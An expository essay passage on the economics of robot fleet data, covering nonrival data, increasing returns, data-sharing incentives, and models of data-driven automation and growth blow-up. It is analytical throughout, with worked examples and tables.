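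Each vehicle can also learn from the road users around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of other road users' movements helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's vehicles, so video from elsewhere might help less. A warehouse robot could also record people and other machines at work, which would add variety to the data without adding robots.

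Rare cases can also come from sources other than a large fleet. Liu and Feng describe methods that generate dangerous scenarios in simulation, and they suggest that models with better reasoning might need fewer examples, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours. If either approach works well for robots, a small company could prepare its robots for problems they have never encountered, and fleet size would matter less.

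## Nonrival data and increasing returns

A recording of a dropped parcel can help one robot or a hundred thousand, because training a model on it does not use it up. Economists call such a good nonrival. A suction cup is rival, since only one robot can use it at a time. Because data is nonrival, each robot in a larger fleet can do more work.

### The replication argument

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each sort 1,000 parcels an hour, or a million in total. It opens a second centre with another 1,000 identical robots and copies the control model to them. If there are enough parcels, the two centres sort two million an hour. Doubling the company's rival inputs, such as robots and conveyor belts, has doubled its output without any new data.

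If the data stock also doubles, capability rises by a factor of 2ᵝ. With β at 0.1, each robot sorts about 1,072 parcels an hour and the fleet sorts 2.14 million. Doubling every input more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

The same argument applies to the production of new robots. Without crowding, doubling the fleet and the data stock multiplies the production rate by 2¹⁺ᵇ. If γ is 2, the loop exponent b is 0.2 and the fleet adds robots 2.3 times as fast as before.

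Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, make this argument for data in general. Chad Jones also wrote the proof about machines and ideas described earlier. If output is F(D, X), where X stands for all the rival inputs, Jones and Tonetti write the two steps as

F(D, λX) = λF(D, X)

F(λD, λX) > λF(D, X)

where λ is any factor greater than 1.

The argument depends on being able to copy the model to every robot at almost no cost. If each robot had to learn only from its own recordings, it would have D/R of data, and the fleet's output would be R·(D/R)ᵝ. Doubling both R and D would leave D/R unchanged, so output would exactly double. In practice, installing a new model is the quickest step in the loop. Each robot needs its own computer to run the model, but the price of the robot includes that computer.

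The extra output from increasing returns also takes time to arrive. If a fleet has recorded data at a constant rate for four years and then doubles in size, its output doubles at once, but its data stock takes another two years to double.

Increasing returns do not guarantee runaway growth. With b at 0.4 and a crowding exponent θ of 0.3, doubling both the fleet and the data stock raises robot production by a factor of 2¹·¹, or 2.14. But if φ is 0.5, doubling the fleet raises the flow of useful data by only 41%. In that case φb is 0.2, which is less than θ, so growth slows.

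### Different bodies, single sites and stale recordings

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Anyone can copy a file of joint angles from a six-jointed arm, but the copy may be of little use to a company whose robots have wheels and two hands.

Suppose a company doubles its fleet by adding an equal number of robots with a different body, and that for training either type, a recording from the other type is worth a fraction w of one from its own. Once the new robots have recorded as much as the old ones, output has risen by a factor of 2(1 + w)ᵝ. With β at 0.2, that factor is 2.30 if recordings transfer perfectly, 2.09 if w is 0.25, and exactly 2 if nothing transfers. In the AgiBot tests, a model pretrained on one type of robot adapted well to a different arm, which suggests that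 w can be well above zero, at least for arms.

Other data is useful only at the site where the robots recorded it, such as the positions of shelves or the places where a conveyor tends to jam. If half of a β of 0.2 comes from such data, opening a second identical site multiplies output by 2¹·¹ instead of 2¹·², because the robots at each site have no more local data than before.

Recordings can also go out of date. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, derive how fast this happens when a company uses data to forecast something that keeps changing. They measure its knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecast, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error. In the simplest case, the quantity it forecasts shifts each period by a random amount with variance v. Without new data, the company's knowledge in the next period is

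Ω/(1 + vΩ)

The more a firm knows, the larger the share of its knowledge it loses each period. It loses 9% if vΩ is 0.1, half if vΩ is 1, and 90% if vΩ is 9. Its old recordings can never be worth more than 1/v in the next period, however many it has. Accounting rules, by contrast, write off data over three years regardless of what it describes, even though the mix of products in a warehouse may shift while a cardboard box's response to suction hardly changes.

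The earlier growth model assumed that a fixed percentage of data goes out of date each year. In the extreme case where only the latest recordings count, D is proportional to Rᵠ and the fleet's growth rate is proportional to R raised to the power φb − θ. Growth still runs away if φb is above θ, because a growing fleet produces more fresh data each year. But if the fleet stopped growing, D would stay constant and the robots would stop improving.

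### Ten companies with a tenth of the data each

Jones and Tonetti point out in *Consumers should own their data* that the same trained algorithm can serve one hospital or a thousand, and that the same data can train the algorithms of one firm or a thousand. A robot company can copy its model across its own fleet without anyone's permission, but it can use another company's recordings only if that company shares them.

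If ten equal companies don't share their recordings, each has a tenth of the total. At β = 0.2, each company's capability is 10⁻⁰·², or about 63%, of what it would be if they pooled everything. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Number of equal companies | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| 10 | 89% | 79% | 63% | 50% |
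| 100 | 79% | 63% | 40% | 25% |

These figures assume that the companies' recordings do not duplicate each other. If duplication left the ten companies' pool with only as much distinct data as five companies would have without overlap, a company using only its own data would reach 72% of the pooled level at β = 0.2.

Separation also slows growth. With β at 0.2, γ and φ at 1, and no crowding, a pooled fleet that doubles in a year at its starting growth rate would take 19 months to double if the companies separated. The blow-up would be about 13 years away instead of about 9. Separation does not change the condition for runaway growth, because every company has the same exponents as the pool.

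The company with the most data gains the least from pooling it. If one company holds half of all recordings and a rival holds 5%, then at β = 0.2, pooling all recordings would raise the leader's capability by 15% and the rival's by 82%, and the leader would lose its advantage.

### What hoarding costs in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti build this conflict into a model of an economy with many firms. Their 2019 working paper uses self-driving cars as an example. A firm's output is

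Y = Dᶯ·L

where L is labour, D is the data it uses, and η plays the role of β. Each unit sold produces one unit of data. If all N firms are alike, each one uses

D = αxY + (1 − α)zNY

Here x is the share of its own data that a firm uses, z is the share of every other firm's data that it may use, and α is the weight on its own data. Nonrivalry adds the term with N. All firms can use the same shared recordings, so each firm has more to learn from as the number of firms grows.

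Because data feeds back into output, output rises with labour to the power 1/(1 − η). At the main value of η, 0.06, the effect is small, and a firm with 10% more labour produces 10.7% more output. If η reached 1, output would become infinite even with a fixed number of workers. When η is below 1, long-run growth in income per person requires a growing population. Robots differ from workers in this respect, because their output can pay for more robots.

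When firms own the data, they use all of it themselves but sell little, because a firm is more likely to be replaced when its competitors know more about its product. Jones and Tonetti assume that selling all its data would raise a firm's yearly replacement rate by 20 percentage points. Being replaced matters to the firm's shareholders but much less to society, since another firm takes over the product. When consumers own the data, they sell it to many firms but hold some back for privacy. The table compares these arrangements with the best possible one, which also takes privacy into account.

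| Arrangement | Share of data that other firms use | Welfare, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

When firms own the data, consumption is about 10% below the best possible level, but consumers' extra privacy is worth about 3%, so the welfare loss is 7.5%. According to the American Economic Association's summary (2020) of the published article, firms hoard data to a similar degree, selling competitors only 25% of what consumers would sell.

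Jones and Tonetti call these results a numerical example and warn against treating them as a formal calibration. The huge loss from a ban depends on the number of firms, around 100,000 in their example. With the size and number of firms held fixed, moving from full sharing to none would lower output by about 52% with 100,000 firms but only 14% with ten (these two figures are not theirs). The loss for an industry with a few robot makers would therefore be much closer to 14%, unless its η were higher.

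A robot maker's customers are often companies. If GXO owned the recordings from Apptronik's robots in its warehouses, it could license them to several robot makers and benefit from better machines. But GXO also competes with other warehouse operators, so it might hoard the recordings for the same reason a robot maker would.

If every firm sells its data to a quarter of the others, the benefit grows with the industry, whereas selling to a fixed number, such as ten, gives each firm only a one-time gain. In their slides, Jones and Tonetti raise the possibility of mandatory sharing for specific purposes, such as airplane safety after a crash. They also note that firms forced to share have less reason to collect data. For robots, a rule limited to accidents would cover the recordings that a single fleet has most trouble collecting, while letting companies keep the advantage of their everyday data.

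Hoarding is less of a problem in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, where firms trade data in a competitive market and the long-run result is socially efficient. The model assumes that a firm loses part of the data it sells, and treats this as a real loss of knowledge. If firms use data only to take customers from each other, the market produces too much data. Whether robot makers share too little therefore depends partly on why they refuse. Refusing to share to protect a market position benefits only the firm, but refusing because recordings are expensive to convert to another company's format also saves society that expense.

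### Data that improves forecasts

The two models also differ on whether more data can keep raising productivity. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a firm chooses a production technique, and the quality of its goods depends on how close that technique is to the best one. The best technique keeps changing, and data helps the firm forecast it. In a simple version, expected quality is

A = Aₘₐₓ − 1/Ω − u

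where u is the loss from events that no data can predict. More data shrinks 1/Ω toward zero, but quality can never exceed Aₘₐₓ − u.

An invented example shows how this differs from a power law. Let A = 90 − 50/Ω.

| Knowledge Ω | Quality A | Gain from doubling Ω | Elasticity at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 63% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 85 | 2.9% | 0.059 |
| 100 | 89.5 | 0.3% | 0.006 |

At Ω = 10, the forecasting model's elasticity is almost the same as Jones and Tonetti's η of 0.06, so measuring it there could not distinguish the two models. But with a hundred times as much knowledge, Jones and Tonetti's power law predicts 32% higher productivity, while the forecasting model predicts 6%.

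Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data can sustain growth in their model only if perfect forecasts would make output infinite and nothing that matters for production is fundamentally random. They consider both conditions implausible. A firm that knew everything about tomorrow could at most produce tomorrow's output today, which is a finite amount. Similarly, a robot with perfect predictions of how every parcel would move would still need time to swing its arm.

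Both pairs of economists accept that data is nonrival, but they differ over the curve that relates data to productivity. Jones and Tonetti use a power law, which has no ceiling, and say they chose it partly because it is easy to work with. They suspect that sharing data would still raise productivity even if the returns to data had a ceiling. A ceiling is therefore a stronger objection to predictions of endless acceleration than to the case for pooling data.

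The forecasting model seems closer to the truth for a robot that does a fixed set of jobs, since such a robot can only approach perfect performance. Farboodi and Veldkamp allow an exception if firms use data for research. Each improvement then adds to the previous level of quality, and growth can continue. For example, a robot company might use recordings to design better grippers or to teach its robots new kinds of work. Farboodi and colleagues likewise distinguish data used for forecasting from data used to train models that firms can duplicate at scale.

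In Farboodi and Veldkamp's economy, each firm also has diminishing returns to capital, so it chooses a finite amount of capital. A robot fleet without crowding has no such limit, so the fleet in the earlier model could keep growing after capability reached its ceiling.

In their model, a firm can have increasing returns from the data its sales produce until it reaches the ceiling, and its knowledge can follow an S-shaped curve. A new firm may have to sell at a loss at first to acquire data, which they compare with Amazon's loss of $2.8 billion in its early days. A firm that produces very little can remain stuck with poor products. Buying data from others helps a firm build knowledge faster, so newcomers would be hurt most if established robot makers hoarded their data.

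### Evidence from Amazon's sales forecasts

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured returns to data at Amazon. They tested how the accuracy of sales forecasts changed with the weeks of data on a product and the number of products in a category. In theory, part of the error should fall with the square root of each, so four times as much data would halve that part. Forecasts improved as a product's history grew longer, but adding products made almost no difference.

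In the robot experiments, variety of objects and places improved performance more than repetition did, which suggests that robot learning does not follow the Amazon result. If it did, recordings of new products would not help with old ones, and a fleet that expanded into new work would have constant returns. The difference is probably because sales of one toaster reveal little about demand for another, while a suction cup grips both toasters' boxes in much the same way. The Amazon result probably applies better to site-specific knowledge, such as when deliveries arrive.

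Amazon's forecasts also improved for reasons other than the amount of data. In the 2018 version of the study, Bajari and colleagues found that overall accuracy rose over time after accounting for the number of weeks and products. They attribute this rise to new models and better technology. The gains across Generalist AI's successive models likewise reflect both more data and better technology.

Jones and Tonetti had no direct estimate of η across firms. They guessed that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP, which implies an η of about 0.06, and treated 10% as an upper limit, which implies 0.12. As a check, they fitted power laws to tests of image-recognition software, mostly with 10 million to 300 million training images. The error rate fell with an exponent between 0.03 and 0.14, and the curve showed little sign of flattening. They did not use these values for η because they did not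 know how much a lower error rate raises productivity.

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate the value of data for the whole US economy, using the accuracy of public companies' sales forecasts as a measure of what firms know. They calculate that GDP should have been 3–6% higher each year from 2003 to 2018, because customers give firms data in partial exchange for goods and official statistics leave out the value of that data. Data can have a large total value even if additional data has a low return, so this estimate does not give a value for β.

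A robot company could run a version of the Amazon test on its own fleet. It would train one model on recordings from a single site and another on the same recordings plus those from ten other sites, then test both at the original site. If the second model did no better, the extra recordings would be useful only at the sites where the robots made them, and opening more sites would bring no increasing returns.

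## A model in which each task produces its own training data

When a robot company moves from sorting parcels to folding clothes, its old recordings may help very little. Farboodi and colleagues account for this by giving each task its own data stock. Their model is the closest published one to the fleet-data loop, but it covers AI in general and has no estimates from robots.

### The parts of the model

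The economy has a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, so each single task is a negligible part of the whole. People or machines can do any of them. K is the stock of machines, which includes computers as well as robots. In task i, one unit of machinery produces

Aᵢ = fᵢ·Dᵢᶯ

where Dᵢ is the data on that task and fᵢ is a constant that reflects how well the task turns data into productivity. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each extra recording helps less than the one before. It corresponds to β in the fleet model, with capability measured as output per machine.

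A worker produces one unit in any task. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does all of it. People may still do a task that machines could do, because the machines are more valuable in other tasks. Farboodi and colleagues call a task automated when machines do it.

The data on each task grows by the task's output:

dDᵢ/dt = yᵢ

In this model, human work also generates training data. People who fold clothes, for example, produce the data that later trains machines to replace them. Applied to robots, the model assumes that someone records the work, such as with handheld grippers and cameras.

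The tasks combine into a single final good:

Y = (∫ yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest one limits output. For example, a parcel must be both sorted and delivered. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and the economy can use more of one to make up for less of another.

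### A two-task example

Suppose machines do two tasks, sorting and folding, with the same f and η = 0.2. If sorting has 100 times as much data, a machine is 2.5 times as productive at sorting as at folding. In a competitive market, the number of machines in each task is proportional to Aᵢ to the power σ − 1, so each task's output is proportional to Aᵢ to the power σ. Folding catches up if sorting produces less than 100 times as much new data as folding does.

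| σ | Share of machines that sort | New sorting data per unit of new folding data | Sorting's lead in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.6 | Shrinks |
| 3 | 86% | 16 | Shrinks |
| 5 | 98% | 100 | Stays the same |
| 6 | 99% | 251 | Grows |

At σ = 0.5, the economy needs both tasks, so most machines go to the one they do badly. At σ = 6, the economy uses mainly the cheaper task, which then gets most of the new data and becomes even cheaper. In general, if sorting has x times as much data as the other task, it produces x^(ση) times as much new data. Sorting's lead therefore shrinks if σ is below 1/η, which is 5 here.

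Proposition 1 covers values of σ up to 1/η. It states that machines eventually do almost every task, and that the ratio of data between any two tasks settles at

(f₁/f₂)^(σ/(1 − ση))

Lagging tasks may catch up only in the weak sense that the ratio between tasks settles at a fixed value, which can be very large. If sorting turns data into productivity twice as well as folding, the ratio of sorting to folding settles at 1.5 for σ = 0.5, 181 for σ = 3 and about 35 trillion for σ = 4.5. At σ = 1/η the formula divides by zero, and sorting's lead would grow forever. The catch-up result therefore holds only for σ below 1/η, unless the tasks have equal f.

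Automation becomes complete because people's work keeps producing data on the tasks they still do. Machine productivity in those tasks rises without limit, while the cost of machines relative to labour stays bounded, so machines can eventually do each task more cheaply than people. When tasks are complements, automation becomes complete for any productivity curve that rises without limit, even one that rises only logarithmically.

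Proposition 2 applies when σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data. At σ = 6, f for the hardest tasks has to be less than 83% of the average for the tasks that are easier to automate. Under these conditions, people always keep some share of tasks. In a simulation with σ = 5.5 and η = 0.2, people even took back tasks that machines had taken over.

With β between 0.05 and 0.3, the range suggested earlier for robots, 1/η is between about 3 and 20. The elasticity of substitution for the economy as a whole is probably lower. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared prices and spending across 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell the most generally took a slightly smaller share of spending, which implies an elasticity below 1. This evidence is indirect because the categories are goods rather than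 tasks.

A single company could be in the opposite position. It values a dollar from sorting as much as a dollar from folding, so it will send its robots wherever they earn most until prices there fall. Proposition 2 may therefore describe a robot company's choices better than it describes an economy.

### Spillovers between tasks

The model so far assumes that recordings of one task are useless for any other. Farboodi and colleagues then let each task use a weighted sum of all data, with a separate weight for every pair of tasks. Under Proposition 5, automation becomes complete for any σ if the tasks are connected, meaning that every task benefits from every other, either directly or through a chain of limited length, and the benefit never falls below some minimum strength. For example, recordings of sorting might improve packing, and the extra packing might yield recordings that help with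 folding.

In the two-task example with σ = 6, suppose each recording of sorting is worth 1% of a recording of folding for training a folding machine, and vice versa. The useful data for sorting can then never exceed 100 times the useful data for folding. As sorting machines improve, folding machines also improve and eventually become cheaper than people. Both tasks are eventually fully automated, but sorting ends up with about 123 times as many recordings as folding and 98% of the machines.

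In simulations, the effect of spillovers depends on σ. If tasks are complements, sharing data among more tasks changes little, because their data stocks are already balanced. If tasks are strong substitutes, sharing reverses the decline in automation. In both cases, the automated share rises slowly in the long run, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time.

Spillovers can also be uneven. Farboodi and colleagues divide tasks into a core, which has plenty of data and strong links within it, and a periphery that learns little from the core. For robots, the core might be parcel handling and the periphery housework. Machines enter the periphery once their productivity there reaches

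A_P = [αL/((1 − α)K)]^(1/σ) · A_C^((σ − 1)/σ)

where α is the core's share of tasks, L is the number of workers and A_C is machine productivity in the core. At σ = 2, a fourfold improvement in the core doubles the productivity that machines need in the periphery, because moving a machine out of the core now costs more. Better links within the core can therefore delay automation elsewhere. The formula implies this delay only for σ above 1. At σ = 0.5, the same improvement cuts the required productivity to a quarter.

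Recordings of human work matter most in the periphery. Suppose nobody records housework and warehouse data does not help with it, so A_P never changes. If σ is above 1, the required productivity keeps rising and robots never take over housework. If σ is below 1, the required productivity keeps falling, so robots eventually take over even if they do the work badly, provided they can do it at all. Farboodi and colleagues note that the model can include a minimum amount of data below which machines cannot do a task, and they expect hired people to provide that data at first.

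Markets may also produce the wrong mix of data. In the model, producers share data freely, so none considers how its output today will help others later. Proposition 6 compares the market with a planner who takes this into account, in a simpler economy with two tasks and no workers. Their allocations match only if σ equals 1/η. If σ is lower, the planner initially assigns more machines to the task with less data, giving up some output now to remove a bottleneck sooner. If σ is higher, the planner favours the task with more data. A robot company that keeps its recordings to itself already has a reason to invest in future data, so the case for subsidising pilot projects in lagging tasks is strongest where competitors would also learn from them.

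### Slow automation with a fixed number of machines

If all tasks are identical and share the same amount of data D, the equations become very simple. Each task that people do produces L divided by their share of tasks, and each automated task produces DᶯK divided by the machines' share. Identical tasks have equal output, so

Y = L + DᶯK

and people's share of tasks is L/(L + DᶯK). The elasticity σ drops out, because the economy never has a reason to use more of one task than another.

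Once machines do most of the work, dD/dt is roughly DᶯK. If K is fixed, the data stock then grows as t^(1/(1 − η)), and people's share of tasks falls as t^(−η/(1 − η)). The same rate holds when tasks differ, as long as σ is below 1/η (Proposition 4).

| η | Exponent of time in people's share | Factor by which elapsed time must rise to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | About 524,000 |
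| 0.1 | −0.11 | 512 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 16 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 | 5 |

At η = 0.2, if people do 10% of tasks in year 20 of this phase, they still do 5% in year 320. Output also grows slowly, in proportion to t^0.25.

Automation can be quick before this phase. While the original data stock is much larger than the data added since, the automated share rises roughly in a straight line. In one simulation, it rose steeply and then slowed once machines did about 95% of tasks. Extrapolating from early progress in such an economy would give a misleading estimate of when the last tasks will be automated.

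Because Y = L + DᶯK, one more worker always adds one unit of output, so the wage stays constant however productive the machines become. Proposition 3 extends this analysis to tasks that differ. If σ is at most 1/η, wages can rise at first but eventually level off. Under the conditions of Proposition 2, wages grow without limit, because people keep a permanent share of tasks and benefit from cheaper output in the rest.

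### Unbounded output when the economy builds more machines

The result changes completely if part of the output goes into new machines. Farboodi and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Let Y = AK, and suppose the economy saves a fraction s of output while a fraction δ of machines wears out each year. If A never falls, then

dY/dt ≥ A·dK/dt = A(sY − δK) = (s − δ/A)·A·Y

If A also rises as a power of output, so that A = Yʷ with w > 0, the right-hand side becomes (s − δ/A)·Y¹⁺ʷ. Once A is large, the wear term δ/A is negligible, and Y reaches infinity at a finite date.

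The key claim is that productivity, A, rises as a power, w, of output, Y. Productivity depends on accumulated data, D, with A = Dᶯ. In the long run, machines, K, and data are both built up from output, so K is proportional to D, and Y is proportional to D¹⁺ᶯ. The power w is therefore η/(1 + η), which is about 0.09 when η is 0.1 and is positive for any positive η, however small.

The full proof assumes identical tasks, no spillovers, data that lasts forever, and a saving rate that eventually stays above some positive minimum. It has three steps:

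1. People add data at a steady rate even without machines, so D keeps growing. Eventually sDᶯ exceeds δ, and from then on the stock of machines always grows.
2. Leaving out human work can only slow this economy down. If the economy without workers blows up, the real one does too.
3. Without workers, dD/dt = DᶯK and dK/dt = sDᶯK − δK. Once wear is negligible, K is at least cD for some constant c. Then dD/dt is at least cD¹⁺ᶯ, which blows up.

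Proposition 7 extends the model to households that choose how much to save. It states that there is an optimal path on which output and consumption become unbounded and automation is complete by a finite date. Near that date, the saving rate approaches 1/((1 + η)ν), where ν measures how much households dislike changes in consumption over time. If ν is 2 and η is 0.1, this rate is about 45% of output.

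Once wear is negligible, the time left until blow-up is 1/(ηg), where g is the growth rate of the machine stock (this formula and the comparison that follows are not in the paper). If η is 0.1 and the stock doubles in a year, the time left is about 14 years. In the fleet model, it was 16 years for a loop exponent of 0.1. The times differ because data in the fleet model depends on the number of robots, while here it depends on their output, so a robot that works faster also records more.

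Farboodi and colleagues compare their result with Nordhaus's "supply-side singularity". In Nordhaus's model, the productivity of computers and software rises at a steady rate set by outside factors, and growth accelerates if they can replace labour easily enough, with an elasticity above 1. In a simulation with 10% yearly improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. But in the long run its rate is

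g = h + s·(Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement and Y/K also grows at rate h. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, but it is finite on every date. Nordhaus's practical definition of a singularity is growth above 20% a year, which is far less extreme than infinite output. Data that accumulates with output turns this accelerating growth into a blow-up.

Farboodi and colleagues also don't assume an elasticity of substitution above 1. At any moment, machines and people can be complements because the economy needs the tasks each does. But machines keep taking over tasks and are perfect substitutes for people within each task they take over, so labour stops being a bottleneck. Wages also differ from those in Nordhaus's simulation, where they grow by 200% a year by year 80 even as labour's share of income shrinks.

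Nordhaus also looked for signs of such a singularity in US data up to about 2015. Only two of his six tests were positive, both weakly, and if their trends continued, the singularity would be about a century or more away. One of the two tracked capital's share of income, which had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. The tests predate recent AI, but economists could repeat them to see whether machines are replacing labour as these models require.

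### Which assumptions the blow-up needs

The proof depends on several assumptions that are doubtful for robots. The table shows the effect of removing each one while keeping the rest. These results are calculations from the model's equations, not findings of the paper.

| Assumption | Growth without it |
|---|---|
| Productivity has no ceiling | Exponential, with no blow-up |
| Data lasts forever | Blow-up only if the economy gets past a critical size |
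| Tasks are identical | Still a blow-up if tasks differ moderately; output can be limited if machines can never do some of them |
| New machines and data help immediately | Accelerating, but finite on every date |
| No resource is fixed | Blow-up only if η is high enough; no blow-up if the resource is essential and hard to replace |

#### Productivity and its ceiling

The formula for Aᵢ comes from research on language models, where prediction error (loss) falls as a power of the amount of data. Farboodi and colleagues treat productivity as the inverse of loss, perhaps raised to some power, and call this a "substantial" assumption. They also assume that computing power is plentiful, so only data limits performance.

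Productivity, as the inverse of loss, can grow without limit only if loss can fall to zero, but the loss formula in *Mind to Hand* has a floor above zero. If loss were D^(−0.2) + 0.01, for example, productivity could never exceed 100. Even without such a floor, hardware costs would limit a robot's work per dollar, as in the earlier cost example.

Farboodi and colleagues defend the assumption of unlimited productivity by arguing that automation depends on the cost of doing a task with machines, which would fall to zero anyway if machines kept accumulating. This justifies the assumption for predicting the share of tasks that machines do, but not for predicting the blow-up. With productivity limited to Aₘₐₓ, growth settles at sAₘₐₓ − δ. If a machine can at best produce output worth its own cost in a year (Aₘₐₓ = 1), and the economy saves 25% of output (s) and loses 10% of its machines a year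 (δ), growth settles at 15% a year.

Proposition 7 does not require an exact power law. But if productivity rises only with the logarithm of data, growth accelerates without a blow-up, as in the fleet model with γ = 1.

#### Data that never decays

Farboodi and colleagues argue that old data about a fixed task stays useful because the task does not change, whereas data loses its usefulness over time in the forecasting model of Farboodi and Veldkamp. The simulation equations in the automation paper's appendix still include data decay, but the proof of Proposition 7 omits it.

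Data decay can prevent output from blowing up, as an invented example shows. Suppose people produce one unit of output a year, the economy saves 20% of output, and 10% of machines wear out each year. One unit of machinery produces 0.1·D^0.2, where D is the stock of data, and the economy starts with hardly any machines or data. Reinvested machine output exceeds the loss from wear only once D passes 3,125. If data lasts forever, D takes more than 500 years to pass that level. If 10% of the data loses its value each year, D never passes it, and output settles at about 1.5 times what people produce alone. Even with this decay, output would blow up if the economy started with enough machines and data.

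New tasks would have an effect similar to that of decay, because machines start with no data on them. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people would have a temporary advantage in new tasks, and that their work would produce the data to automate those tasks. If new tasks resemble old ones closely enough, spillovers could let machines take over the new ones almost immediately.

#### Identical tasks

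Farboodi and colleagues say this simplification makes little difference to the blow-up. That is plausible when σ is below 1/η, because the data ratios between tasks stay bounded and the worst task improves along with the others. But the main model also assumes that f is above zero in every task, so enough data makes machines good at any task.

Suppose instead that machines can never do 5% of tasks, and σ is 0.5. Even with unlimited output in all other tasks, total output cannot exceed 400 times what people would produce without machines. If the share is 20%, the limit is 25 times. Either increase would transform the economy, but neither is a blow-up. A robot fleet could face a similar limit if, for example, every home delivery required a person to climb the stairs.

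#### Delays and fixed resources

In this model, output can reach infinity in finite time only if machines and data increase each other without a minimum delay, so a fixed delay in either building machines or retraining them is enough to prevent it. More data alone produces only slow growth, because η is below 1, and more machines alone produce only exponential growth.

A fixed resource such as land weakens the loop between machines and data. If land has a constant 5% share of output, output is proportional to D^(0.95(1 + η)), so a blow-up requires η above 0.053. With a 10% share, the threshold rises to 0.11, just above the central estimate of 0.1 for robots. If other inputs cannot easily replace the resource (an elasticity of substitution below 1), output has an upper limit for any η.

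Nordhaus argues that technology could reduce the resources needed per unit of output as fast as output grows, and notes that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. Physical work offers less room for such reductions. Lifting a five-kilogram parcel by one metre takes at least 49 joules, however good the robot's control model is.

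## Substitution among data, compute and machines

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Farboodi and colleagues use σ to compare tasks, but it also applies to the data, computing power (compute) and physical equipment that make a robot capable. For example, a better control model can make up for a clumsy gripper, but software cannot reduce the minimum energy needed to lift an object.

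### A formula with three inputs

Suppose recordings become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A company that minimises its costs will then use σ percent less data relative to compute. If σ is the same at every mix of inputs, the inputs combine in a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [(D^q + C^q + K^q)/3]^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the combined input to the robot's capability, D is data, C is compute, and K is the equipment built into each robot, such as its cameras, hands and motors. K does not include the number of robots, because extra robots can share the same model. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = (DCK)^(1/3).

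In the table, all three inputs start at 1. Data and compute then grow a hundredfold while the equipment stays the same.

| σ | Y afterwards | Highest possible Y with the same equipment | Rise in Y from 1% more data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.33%, then 0.01% |
| 1 | 22 | No limit | 0.33%, then 0.33% |
| 2 | 49 | No limit | 0.33%, then 0.48% |

The three inputs enter the formula in the same way, so Y would be the same if data or compute were held fixed instead. If all three grew a hundredfold, Y would be 100.

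The last column matters most for the feedback loop, because the data-returns exponent β rises and falls with it. At σ = 0.5, both β and the loop exponent b fall to about 1/34 of their starting values. An engineer who measured β while the equipment was still good enough would not expect this decline.

### The elasticity inside a training law

A common formula for the prediction error of language models contains an elasticity of substitution, although its purpose is to predict errors. In a simplified form with equal exponents, it is

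L = E + aN⁻ʲ + cD⁻ʲ

Here N is the size of the model, E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and a, c and j are constants. Larger models need more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that if the model is too small, more data mostly repeats patterns the model cannot fully represent. If there is too little data, a larger model has too little to learn from.

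A small increase in N lowers L in proportion to aN^−(1 + j), and a small increase in D lowers it in proportion to cD^−(1 + j). At the cheapest mix, the ratio of these two effects equals the ratio of the two prices. (D/N)^(1 + j) is therefore proportional to the relative price, and a 1% change in that price changes D/N by 1/(1 + j) percent. This gives

σ = 1/(1 + j)

Language-model researchers estimated the exponent for model size at about 0.34 in 2022. If both terms have an exponent of 0.34, σ is 1/1.34, or about 0.75. Unlike β, this value does not depend on the scale used to measure capability, because any measure that improves as L falls involves the same trade-off between model size and data.

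Since σ is below 1, compute cannot replace data indefinitely. Suppose the two terms start equal, which is the best split if training compute is proportional to N times D. If the company then loses some of its data, it needs a larger model to keep the same error.

| Data left | Model size needed |
|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 times as large |
| A quarter | 15 times as large |
| An eighth | No size is enough |

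Even an infinitely large model would be worth only as much as a 7.7-fold increase in both model size and data.

Every positive j makes σ less than 1, so anyone who fits this formula has already assumed that data and model size are hard to substitute for each other. The fit estimates only how severe the resulting bottleneck is.

A company can also spend compute on more passes over the same recordings. *Physical AI* reports that the gains from doing this with language models shrink rapidly after about four passes, and much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data from the start.

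### Signs of both bottlenecks in robot training

The language-model exponents are several years old and describe text. Robot researchers have since published curves for data, model size and compute, but apparently no estimate of σ.

Either too little data or too small a model can limit performance. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and varied the amount of data for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models predicted movements better, but the amount of data made a bigger difference. With an eighth or a quarter of the data, errors on new recordings fell at first and then rose as training continued, so more training compute eventually made the model worse. Generalist AI reported, in a company blog post without peer review, that its small models stopped improving however much data they received.

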